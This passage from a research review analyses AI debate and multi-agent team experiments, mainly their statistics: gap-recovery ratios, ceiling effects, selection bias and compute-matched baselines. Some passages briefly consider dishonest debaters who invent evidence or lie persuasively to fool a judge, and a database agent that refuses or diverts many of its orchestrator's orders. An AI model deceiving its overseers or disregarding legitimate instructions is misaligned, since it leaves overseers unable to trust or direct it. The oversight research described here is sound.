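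Debate helped in the new experiments, though it had not helped with similar questions in 2022. The new debates had more rounds, but Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds and that letting human judges ask questions made no difference. A more likely reason is that the new judges could not read the story, so the debaters were their only source of evidence. In 2022, judges could search the story themselves, so quotes and arguments had to add something to what they found.

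Khan and colleagues also tested how much the arguments contributed. Their AI judges did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and verified quotes, and best with quotes alone. This matches the 2022 result that quotes helped people and arguments did not. Most of the gain over the unaided judge may therefore come from two opponents selecting evidence, and little from their arguments about it.

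### The share of the gap recovered

A protocol that raises accuracy from 50% to 70% has done better if experts score 75% than if they score 95%. To take this into account, researchers divide the gain by the largest gain they think possible:

share of the gap recovered = (protocol − baseline) / (expert − baseline)

For Khan and colleagues' AI judges, this ratio is 28 / 44.5, or about 63%, and they report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. For their human judges it is 28 / 29, or 97%, which suggests that debate is almost as good as reading the story.

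That 97% depends heavily on the borrowed expert score. The share falls to 86% if experts would score 92.5% on these questions, as Michael and colleagues estimated for a similar set, and to 70% if they would score 100%. The baseline hardly matters here, since the share is still 97% with an unaided score of 50% instead of 60%.

In general, a small error of e points in the protocol's score moves the share by e divided by the gap. The same error in the expert score moves the share by that amount times the share, and an error of that size in the baseline moves it by that amount times one minus the share. When a protocol comes close to expert level, researchers should therefore spend their effort on measuring the experts.

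All three errors grow as the gap shrinks. Suppose the baseline is 50%, the expert scores 90% and the protocol scores 70%, so the share is 50%. A 2-point error in the protocol's score moves the share by 5 percentage points, to 45% or 55%. If the baseline is instead 86% and the protocol scores 88%, the share is still 50%, but the gap is only 4 points, and the same error moves the share by 50 percentage points, to 0% or 100%.

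Errors of this size are normal. With 128 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points. Even if the baseline and the expert score are exactly right, dividing by a gap of 40 points gives the share a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and dividing by a gap of 4 points gives about 88.

Averaging shares over several tasks makes this worse, because the tasks with the smallest gaps can dominate the result. If a protocol gains 20 points on a task with a gap of 40 and loses 2 points on a task with a gap of 4, the shares are 50% and −50%, and their average is zero. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 18 / 44, or 41%. Publishing the three underlying scores with the share lets readers see which kind of task produced it.

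### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the gap between judge and debaters is one of ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the sixth combined text and images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

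| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle judges as the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate brings little or no benefit when nothing is hidden from the judge. The one significant gain is not strong evidence, because with four judges the chance of at least one p-value this low is about 14% even if debate makes no difference to any of them.

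The five text tasks had 640 questions in total. If debate changed whether the answer was right on 20% of them, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, so a large benefit for the middle judges is unlikely. The image task had only 128 questions and, under the same assumption, could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, so its null result (p = 0.11) is much weaker evidence against a benefit.

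Khan and colleagues had already run into the same difficulty. On tests such as MMLU, a weaker model, Claude 2, did no better when given arguments by two copies of GPT-4 than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten tests, debate beat the simpler methods on only one. The researchers suspected a ceiling effect, because GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions, so they moved to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which it scored below 40%. Debate still did not help. Their impression was that the debaters did not know enough to make a good case for the right answer.

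Even when a debater knows the answer, the judge may not be able to use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Showing a judge the faulty step in a proof doesn't help much if the judge can't follow the proof, whereas a judge who lacks a passage from a story can read it when a debater quotes it.

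The main drawback of creating headroom by hiding a text is that the experiment tests whether a judge can recover missing facts from people who have them, whereas a real supervisor may lack the skill to assess facts that everyone can see. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* makes this objection and adds that a sophisticated enough lie can fool even a well-informed judge. Missing information can also be easily fixed by showing the judge the text, but a lack of skill has no such easy remedy. In all of Kenton and colleagues' tests with a hidden article, giving the judge the article worked better than debate, even for the weakest judge.

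Still, some real problems resemble a hidden text, because nobody can read all the literature on a medical question or every line of a large program. Michael and colleagues make this argument for their design, in which debaters also had to choose a little evidence from far more than the judge could take in. Their results are reasonable evidence that debate helps with that kind of problem if the judge can trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

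How the consultant's answer is chosen also affects how good debate looks by comparison. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task when they assigned the consultant's answer at random, but they considered this a weak baseline. They also analysed cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks that answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 88%, compared with 50% under random assignment. Judges in these consultancies were more accurate than judges in the matching debates. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges caught the error much more often in a debate, which matters more to someone worried about a persuasive and mistaken AI.

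### Choosing questions that somebody failed

Researchers can also create headroom by discarding easy questions. Both hidden-text studies kept a question only if most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong and every reader without a time limit got it right. This selects harder questions with clearer answers, but it also keeps some questions that met the criteria by chance.

Suppose all the questions are equally hard and a hurried reader has a 50% chance of answering any of them correctly. Five hurried readers try each question, and the researchers keep the questions that at most two readers got right. Half of the questions will pass by chance, and the five readers will have averaged 31% on those. A new hurried reader will score 50% on them, because they are no harder than the questions the researchers threw away. If the researchers use the 31% as their baseline and give the new reader a useless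 protocol, they will measure a gain of 19 points.

The same thing happens to the experts. If three unhurried readers each have a 90% chance of being right, all three will be right on about 73% of the questions. The three score 100% on those questions, but a new expert would score 90%. The gap therefore appears to run from 31% to 100%, when it really runs from 50% to 90%. A protocol that does nothing would score 50% and seem to recover 27% of the gap.

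Real questions differ in difficulty, so a filter like this removes many that really are easy, and the false gain is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid the false gain completely by testing new people on the remaining questions. Neither hidden-text study used the hurried readers' scores as its baseline, so this error doesn't explain their gains. The studies also didn't treat the experts' 100% as an expert score. But a reader who took both figures from the description of the filter would make this mistake.

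*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* selects questions by the experts' answers instead of the judge's. It keeps only questions on which two AI consultants gave different answers and one of them was right. This removes the questions that both consultants could answer and those that neither could. It also avoids a falsely low baseline for the judge, because the judge's answers don't affect the selection.

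On the remaining questions, judges scored 49.2% with debate, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They scored 62.1% when the consultants tried to resolve their disagreement and could change their minds. This 12.9-point difference applies only to disputed questions and would probably be smaller on a whole test.

### People with mistaken beliefs

More recent studies have looked for gaps that don't depend on a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

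Each condition had 448 sessions, but participants completed an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies, so each condition had only about 50 to 70 people. If the correlation between one person's answers was 0.1, the 10-point difference between the final scores would still be about 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence that debate beats consultancy here. The gain over the judges' starting point was about 7 points, much smaller than the 28 points that Khan and colleagues measured with a hidden text.

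### May 2026: the critic has to be better than the judge

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers hid nothing from the judge. In the debate condition, a critic, another copy of the stronger model, also said whether it agreed and why. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The gains in this table use the researchers' measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

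| Debater and judge | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Difference | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
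| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |

Solve rates would have been a poor guide for choosing pairs. Among the three code pairings, only the one with the smallest difference in solve rates showed a gain. That gain was 14.0 points, but it fell to 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge.

The gap between the critic's and the judge's ability to recognise a correct solution did predict the result. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at this, and judges who saw its verdict scored within 3 points of it. In the other two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or only 0.7 points better.

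The critic was effectively the expert in these experiments, and its score set the ceiling. The two null results come from pairings in which the gap between judge and critic was close to zero, so dividing by it to get the share of the gap recovered would be meaningless. The result for the gpt-oss pairing is fairly precise, since its p-value of 0.23 implies a margin of error of about 2.3 points. It is good evidence that debate did little for that pair, but weak evidence about debate with a better critic.

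Elasky and colleagues found a second difference between the pairings. In the successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always checked the solution themselves. In the gpt-oss pairing, the share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the judges mostly summarised what they had been told. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Giving one of those judges a much better critic would help separate them. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings.

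Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who also saw rebuttals. In the successful pairings, the two versions led to the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time.

### October 2026: people improved and most AI judges did not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. The table shows results for the people who judged alone and the AI models given no instructions about what to believe.

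| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | +0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | +0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | −0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | −1.06 |

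The gains for people (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss, but Gemini 3 Flash's gain was not. Yet on the log-odds scale, debate helped Gemini 3 Flash about as much as it helped people. Gemini 3 Flash started at 93% and could gain at most 7 points, so this null result looks like a ceiling effect. Carro and colleagues say the models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which left the models "little room for improvement".

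A ceiling can't explain the losses, however. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, although its loss was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and Gemma fell to about chance even though it had more room to improve than any other model in the table. The title's claim about weaker AI models fits Gemma well but fits Gemini 3 Flash badly.

The human result is also harder to interpret because the debate group started unusually low. Guessing would score 50%, and the study's other four groups of people started between 50% and 52%. If people in the debate group were guessing at first, their score would tend to rise towards 50% on a second guess, with or without a debate. Keeping questions that a pilot worker failed produces the same false gain, but here the cause would be an unlucky first set of guesses. Comparison with the consultancy group, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, does not correct for this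 because that group did not start low.

Two of the other groups also read debates before discussing them, one with other people and one with AI models. After reading the debate, the first group's score rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the second's from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The percentages imply 324 people across the three groups, with an average gain of about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

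Carro and colleagues also created headroom artificially, by instructing AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's starting accuracy fell to 52%, but this was an average of 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Almost half of the judgements were therefore near the ceiling and the rest near the floor, rather than in the most sensitive part of the scale. Debate moved the first group up to 93% and the second down to 8%, so the average hardly changed, at 51%. The instructions also told the judge both to keep to its assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how the model handled that conflict.

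Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters were only slightly more capable than the commercial AI judges, which may partly explain the mixed results. They suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither too small nor too large, and the results of Kenton and colleagues tentatively support this. The human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since the gap was presumably largest for them and they still improved. The study also compared different judges instead of varying the gap directly. A better test would keep the judge and the statements the same, use a series of debaters ranging from no better than the judge to far stronger, and newly measure how well each debater can tell the true statements from the false ones.

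## 2025 and 2026: when extra workers stop helping a strong single model

Debate helped judges in recent experiments mainly when the critic was better than the judge. In a team made of copies of one model, no member is better than the others, so any benefit has to come from dividing the work, checking it or using more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that such teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, an effect they call capability saturation. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as web search or file editing, and adjusts to the results.

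### 260 combinations of model, team and task

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, first reported 180 configurations in December 2025 and extended the study to 260 in 2026. A configuration is one model working in one arrangement on one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five arrangements, which were a single agent and four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. "Centralised" teams had an orchestrator that divided the task and checked the results. "Decentralised" teams discussed the task until they agreed. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator and also let agents message each other.

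The researchers gave single agents and teams the same average reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one), and the same maximum number of steps. A team of three would therefore have had about 1,600 tokens per agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
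| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |

The largest loss is bigger than the largest gain in percentage points, although it is smaller as a relative change. The loss is a fall of 40 percentage points, from 56.8% to 17.0%, which is a relative change of 70.0%. The gain is a rise of 28 points, a relative change of 80.8%. The loss is also larger in log-odds (1.86 against 1.16).

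Kim and colleagues explained these two results by looking at how the agents worked. In Finance Agent, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team used one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two agents were unnecessary because looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

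The best team beat the single agent on all three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45%, and on only one of the three where it scored higher. But that one, WorkBench, has the highest single-agent score of all six. The gain on Terminal-Bench is only 0.6 points, with 160 attempts per arrangement, and could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores also biases the comparison towards teams.

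### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues did not find the threshold by comparing tasks just below and just above 45%. They calculated it from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. They first rescaled each quantity to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With z for the rescaled single-agent score, the two terms behind the threshold add up to:

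(0.040 − 0.236 × z) × (rescaled logarithm of one plus the number of agents)

The bracket becomes negative when z rises above 0.17, so according to this formula, extra agents start to do harm when the single-agent score is 0.17 standard deviations above average. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a score of about 45%.

The data do not fix this crossing point precisely. The first coefficient, 0.040, is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.487; 95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155). Even if 0.236 were exactly right, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If the first coefficient were zero, the crossing would be at the average single-agent score on the chosen benchmarks, which was 46.6% in this study. The threshold may therefore largely reflect the choice of benchmarks.

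The formula also holds everything else constant, including the amount of communication and the team's efficiency. In practice, adding agents changes both. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3.

The claim that teams help less as the single agent improves depends on the second coefficient, −0.236. This coefficient is statistically significant when the analysis treats the 260 configurations as independent (p = 0.004). But the configurations come from only six benchmarks, and after allowing for this clustering, Kim and colleagues described the result as "directional" rather than confirmed. They still call capability saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single-agent score itself remained significant. However, that coefficient is positive, which shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as a single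 agent, not that adding agents helps less on those tasks.

The full regression fits modestly, with an R² (the share of variation in scores it accounts for) of 0.463 on the data used to fit it and 0.373 on held-out configurations. A simpler regression using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so all the coordination measures and their interactions added only 0.013. The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the regression predicted scores poorly on a benchmark that was not in the data used to fit it.

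The regression did better at ranking arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. In a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. The regression had also used both benchmarks.

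### How coordination can do real harm

The PlanCraft result is strong evidence that coordination can do harm. All four kinds of team scored at least 22 points below the single agent. Because each team had the same total budget as the single agent, part of the harm may have come from giving each agent less budget for reasoning. The loss might be smaller if every agent had a full budget.

Discussion can also do harm by changing correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a threshold from this possibility. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a worker with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a worker with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right before the round, discussion corrects a × (1 − p) and spoils b × p. The change in accuracy is:

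a × (1 − p) − b × p = a − (a + b) × p

This is zero when p equals a/(a + b). Discussion raises accuracy when p is below that value and lowers it when p is above. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

| Right before discussion | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 points | 8 points | 50% |
| 60% | 12 points | 12 points | 60% |
| 80% | 6 points | 16 points | 70% |

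The workers are equally good at discussion in every row. The stronger group loses accuracy because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to turn wrong. Each further round halves both groups' remaining distance from 60%.

A threshold of 45% would require a to be about 82% of b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose that ratio to match the reported threshold and had no measurements of either rate for the teams that Kim and colleagues tested. The calculation therefore shows how capability saturation could arise but isn't evidence that saturation arose this way. It also assumes that a worker is equally likely to switch whether one colleague disagrees or all of them do.

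Measuring the two rates requires a control group. If a worker has a 70% chance of getting any question right and answers everything a second time without talking to anyone, about 70% of its wrong answers will become right and 30% of its right ones will become wrong. This gives a "threshold" of 70% without any discussion. PACE therefore recommends comparing the answer changes in a discussion with those of workers who receive no messages, or irrelevant ones.

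A reliable check on proposed changes would raise the threshold. If a program that runs tests accepted 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, the example's rate of good changes would become 0.27 and its rate of bad changes 0.02, and discussion would help any group with accuracy below about 93%. Saturation caused by spoiled answers is therefore a problem with unchecked discussion, and a better protocol could change where it begins.

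### How a threshold can appear without saturation

PACE gives three reasons for doubting any threshold based on the single agent's score. Percentage scores compress gains near 100%, high-scoring and low-scoring tasks usually come from different benchmarks and models, and teams may have used more computation than the single agent.

Compression is a weak explanation for a change at 45%, which is near the middle of the scale. Help worth 0.5 in log-odds would raise a score of 35% by 12.0 points and a score of 55% by 11.8 points. The gain would shrink to 6.8 points at a starting score of 80%. Flawed tasks could lower the ceiling and bring the compression closer to the middle, but compression alone would not produce losses.

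Finance Agent produced nearly all of the gain below 45%, and PlanCraft produced most of the loss above it. On the other four benchmarks, the best team scored within 3.5 points of the single agent. Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ in both difficulty and how easily agents can work in parallel. Kim and colleagues gave the two almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42) and attributed the opposite results to the structure of the tasks. Testing saturation separately would require easy and hard versions of the same kind of task.

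Chance errors can also create a false decline in the gain from extra agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that the measured gain tends to fall as the measured single-agent score rises, even when the true gain is the same everywhere. When a single agent scores low by chance, the team's gain over it looks larger.

For example, suppose teams and single agents are equally good, each attempts 20 tasks, and true success rates average 45% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance adds an error of about 11 points to each single-agent score. If the two systems' errors are independent, a single agent that scores 10 points higher will appear to gain about 3.5 points less from a team. Kim and colleagues' regression may have a similar bias, because 52 of its 260 configurations are single agents whose scores also serve as the baselines.

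An appendix to PACE looks for a threshold in 235 comparisons from four studies. Kim and colleagues supplied 18 of these. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens and compared them on questions that require several facts. Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded the cost of automatically designed teams. Choi and colleagues tested discussions among five copies of a model.

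| Study | Average gain when the single agent scores below 45% | Average gain at 45% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | −0.4 points (70 comparisons) | −1.4 points (26) |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | −0.3 points (54) | −1.1 points (53) |
| Kim and colleagues | +5.6 points (9) | −13.9 points (9) |
| Choi and colleagues | +11.2 points (2) | +3.4 points (12) |

Only Kim and colleagues' data change from a gain to a loss. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also fitted a line in log-odds that could bend at 45%. If saturation removed the gains above that point, the line should bend downwards. Across all four studies, the slope changed by +0.03 (standard error 0.17), so there was no sign of a bend. In Kim and colleagues' 18 comparisons, the estimated bend was upwards.

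This is evidence against a sharp threshold that applies to every task, but it doesn't rule out a gradual decline. In all four studies, teams did worse relative to single agents when the single agent scored above 45%. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would chance errors in the baseline. The analysis was also post hoc, and its standard errors are calculated as if comparisons from the same study were independent.

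### The same computation without the team

Five agents that exchange answers over three rounds write 15 replies and read many of each other's messages. A single agent that answers once uses far less computation, so it is a poor baseline for testing whether the exchange helped. A better baseline is repeated sampling, in which the same model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is used.

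PACE collects 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single pass and repeated sampling, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those the team did not beat repeated sampling. Only 15 of the 53 had beaten the single pass by more than chance would readily explain, so many of the 53 advantages over a single pass may have been due to chance.

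Choi and colleagues' study is the clearest case. A single run averaged 67.0%, and a vote among five agents' initial answers averaged 74.7%, with no computation beyond producing those answers. After the same agents discussed their answers, the average fell by about 3 points to 71.5%, so the gain over a single run did not come from the discussion.

The other comparisons are less well controlled, because most of the studies did not verify that repeated sampling and the team used equal computation. PACE therefore takes into account which side used more. If a baseline used no more computation than the team and did at least as well, the team had no advantage at that level of computation. The team is credited with a gain only if it beat a baseline that used at least as much computation as it did. If it beat a baseline that used less, the result is undecided. Under this rule, and with single passes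 included among the baselines, 356 of the 516 configurations showed no advantage, 51 showed a gain, and 109 were undecided.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. The model scored 40.8% in a single pass. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, using as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. Debate thus scored 16 points higher than the single pass but 1.5 points lower than the vote. The margin of error on the difference between debate and the vote runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 3.5, which leaves room for only a small benefit from debate.

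Too small a token budget can also make teams look good. When Tran and Kiela allowed only 100 thinking tokens, teams led single agents by 7.7 points, but both had to stop before they finished reasoning. Teams trailed by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000.

Across eight studies that used repeated sampling or a matched budget as the baseline, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below the baseline and failed to beat it in 74% of 474 comparisons. In the ninth study, teams scored about 2 points higher at roughly comparable cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the studies through a systematic search, and six of the nine were sceptical audits, so these averages don't show how often teams help in general.

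These results are also better evidence about discussion than about task decomposition. In many of the experiments, every agent saw the whole question and answered it before exchanging messages. PACE proves that such an exchange can't add information about the answer, though it can give the agents more time to process what they already have. Workers who each see different evidence could give one another new information. Repeated sampling is also hard to apply to a long report or a piece of software, because no two attempts are the same and there is therefore no simple way to count votes.

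### October 2026: a test in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their single agent talked to the customer and used the company's database itself. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that carried out the orchestrator's instructions and an adviser that interpreted company policy. All three were copies of the same model.

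They ran 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and company. Thirteen combinations passed their basic checks for technical faults. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of these and about the same in the other. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two combinations, and its score in a third was too close to 45% to classify.

| Company and model | Single agent | Team | Gain in points | Gain with no token limit for the team |
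|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| Telephone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | +0.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | +1.3 |

The rule predicted the right direction in 10 of the 12 combinations that it could classify. All 10 were above 45%, and in each the rule correctly predicted that the single agent would do better. In the other two, which were below 45%, it predicted a benefit from the team, but the team lost. Always predicting a win for the single agent would have been right all 12 times.

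For the third combination, the team gained 10 points when a different model played the customer, with a margin of error from 1 to 19 points. This is weak evidence for the rule because Yang and Shi made many comparisons and did not correct for that.

The team's token limit caused much of its overall loss. Yang and Shi let the single agent run without a limit and gave the team four times the tokens needed to cover three quarters of the single agent's conversations. A third of the team's conversations still ran out of tokens, and these accounted for 74% of its average loss. Without a limit, the team using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team using GPT-5 nano at the telephone company still scored 10 points below the single agent, so the limit doesn't explain all of the loss.

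The team also failed a check that Yang and Shi had set in advance, which required the database agent to carry out exactly as written at least 90% of the orchestrator's orders to change the database. It did so for only about 25%. The orchestrator had not been given the descriptions of the database tools. It named a tool that didn't exist in 13% of its orders, and the database agent refused or diverted 41% of them. After Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the descriptions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written in a small trial, still short of 90%. They did not repeat the main experiment with this change.

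This makes the two losses below 45% weak evidence about teams in general. A team whose manager doesn't know what the workers can do might lose at any level of difficulty. The results do show that a low single-agent score isn't enough to make a team worthwhile, so someone who uses the 45% rule to choose a design could choose badly.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is weak. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34% at the telephone company but averaged 78% at the other two. Yang and Shi measured each model's ability by its scores at the other companies, which avoids the false decline described above. They found no reliable relationship between ability and gain, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a steep decline.

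### Tasks that one run cannot finish

Decomposition has more room to help on long tasks, because even rare errors at individual steps make a single very long run almost certain to fail.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly. Each call to the model proposed a single move. For each move, the system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted and counted the rest as votes until one answer was three votes ahead.

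If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes are for the same answer, the chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))³).

| Accuracy of one vote | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 moves without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 730 | practically 0% |
| 99% | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 99.8% | 1 in 124 million | 99% |

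Without voting, even a worker that is right 99.8% of the time would almost certainly fail. But voting can't fix a mistake the model makes consistently, because most of the votes would be wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi is as sequential as PlanCraft, where dividing the work greatly reduced performance. But each MAKER worker had a useful job, and it received the current position of the discs and a rule for choosing the next move, which was all it needed. Handovers in Relay, the 2018 programming experiment, were much harder because players had to make sense of a growing program and pages of notes. Tasks with many steps in a fixed order can therefore suit decomposition if each worker needs to know only a little about the earlier steps.

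A single unbroken run is a weak baseline for this result, because a single agent that can write and run code could write a short program that solves the puzzle perfectly. The researchers also supplied the division into moves and the rule for choosing them. MAKER is strong evidence that many small, checked steps can reliably carry out a known plan, but it doesn't show that AI models can find a plan for a problem nobody has broken down.

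In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide more of how to divide the task. They stored a long text outside the model, and the model could write code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. On a test that requires comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 alone scored close to zero and the recursive version scored 58%. A version that could write code but not call a model on the pieces scored about 44%. Most of the gain therefore came from letting one model handle the text through code, and delegation added about 14 points.

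Kim and colleagues' data also include a single agent close to the floor. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 tasks (5%) alone and seven (35%) in a centralised team. If the two scores came from separate groups of tasks, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, and this was the most striking result among nine models on that benchmark and Terminal-Bench. The result is promising enough to repeat with more tasks, but 20 tasks are too few to establish a gain.

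A low baseline can also result from how researchers divide the information. In another experiment in PACE, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each received only some of the facts about four candidates. Each partial set of facts pointed to the wrong candidate, and only the combined facts pointed to the right one. A vote among the five was right 7.7% of the time. Debate raised this to 18.2%, which was still below the 25% expected from guessing, while a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the debaters' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy was 24.8%, so the gain over the vote is not evidence that the agents learned anything useful from one another.
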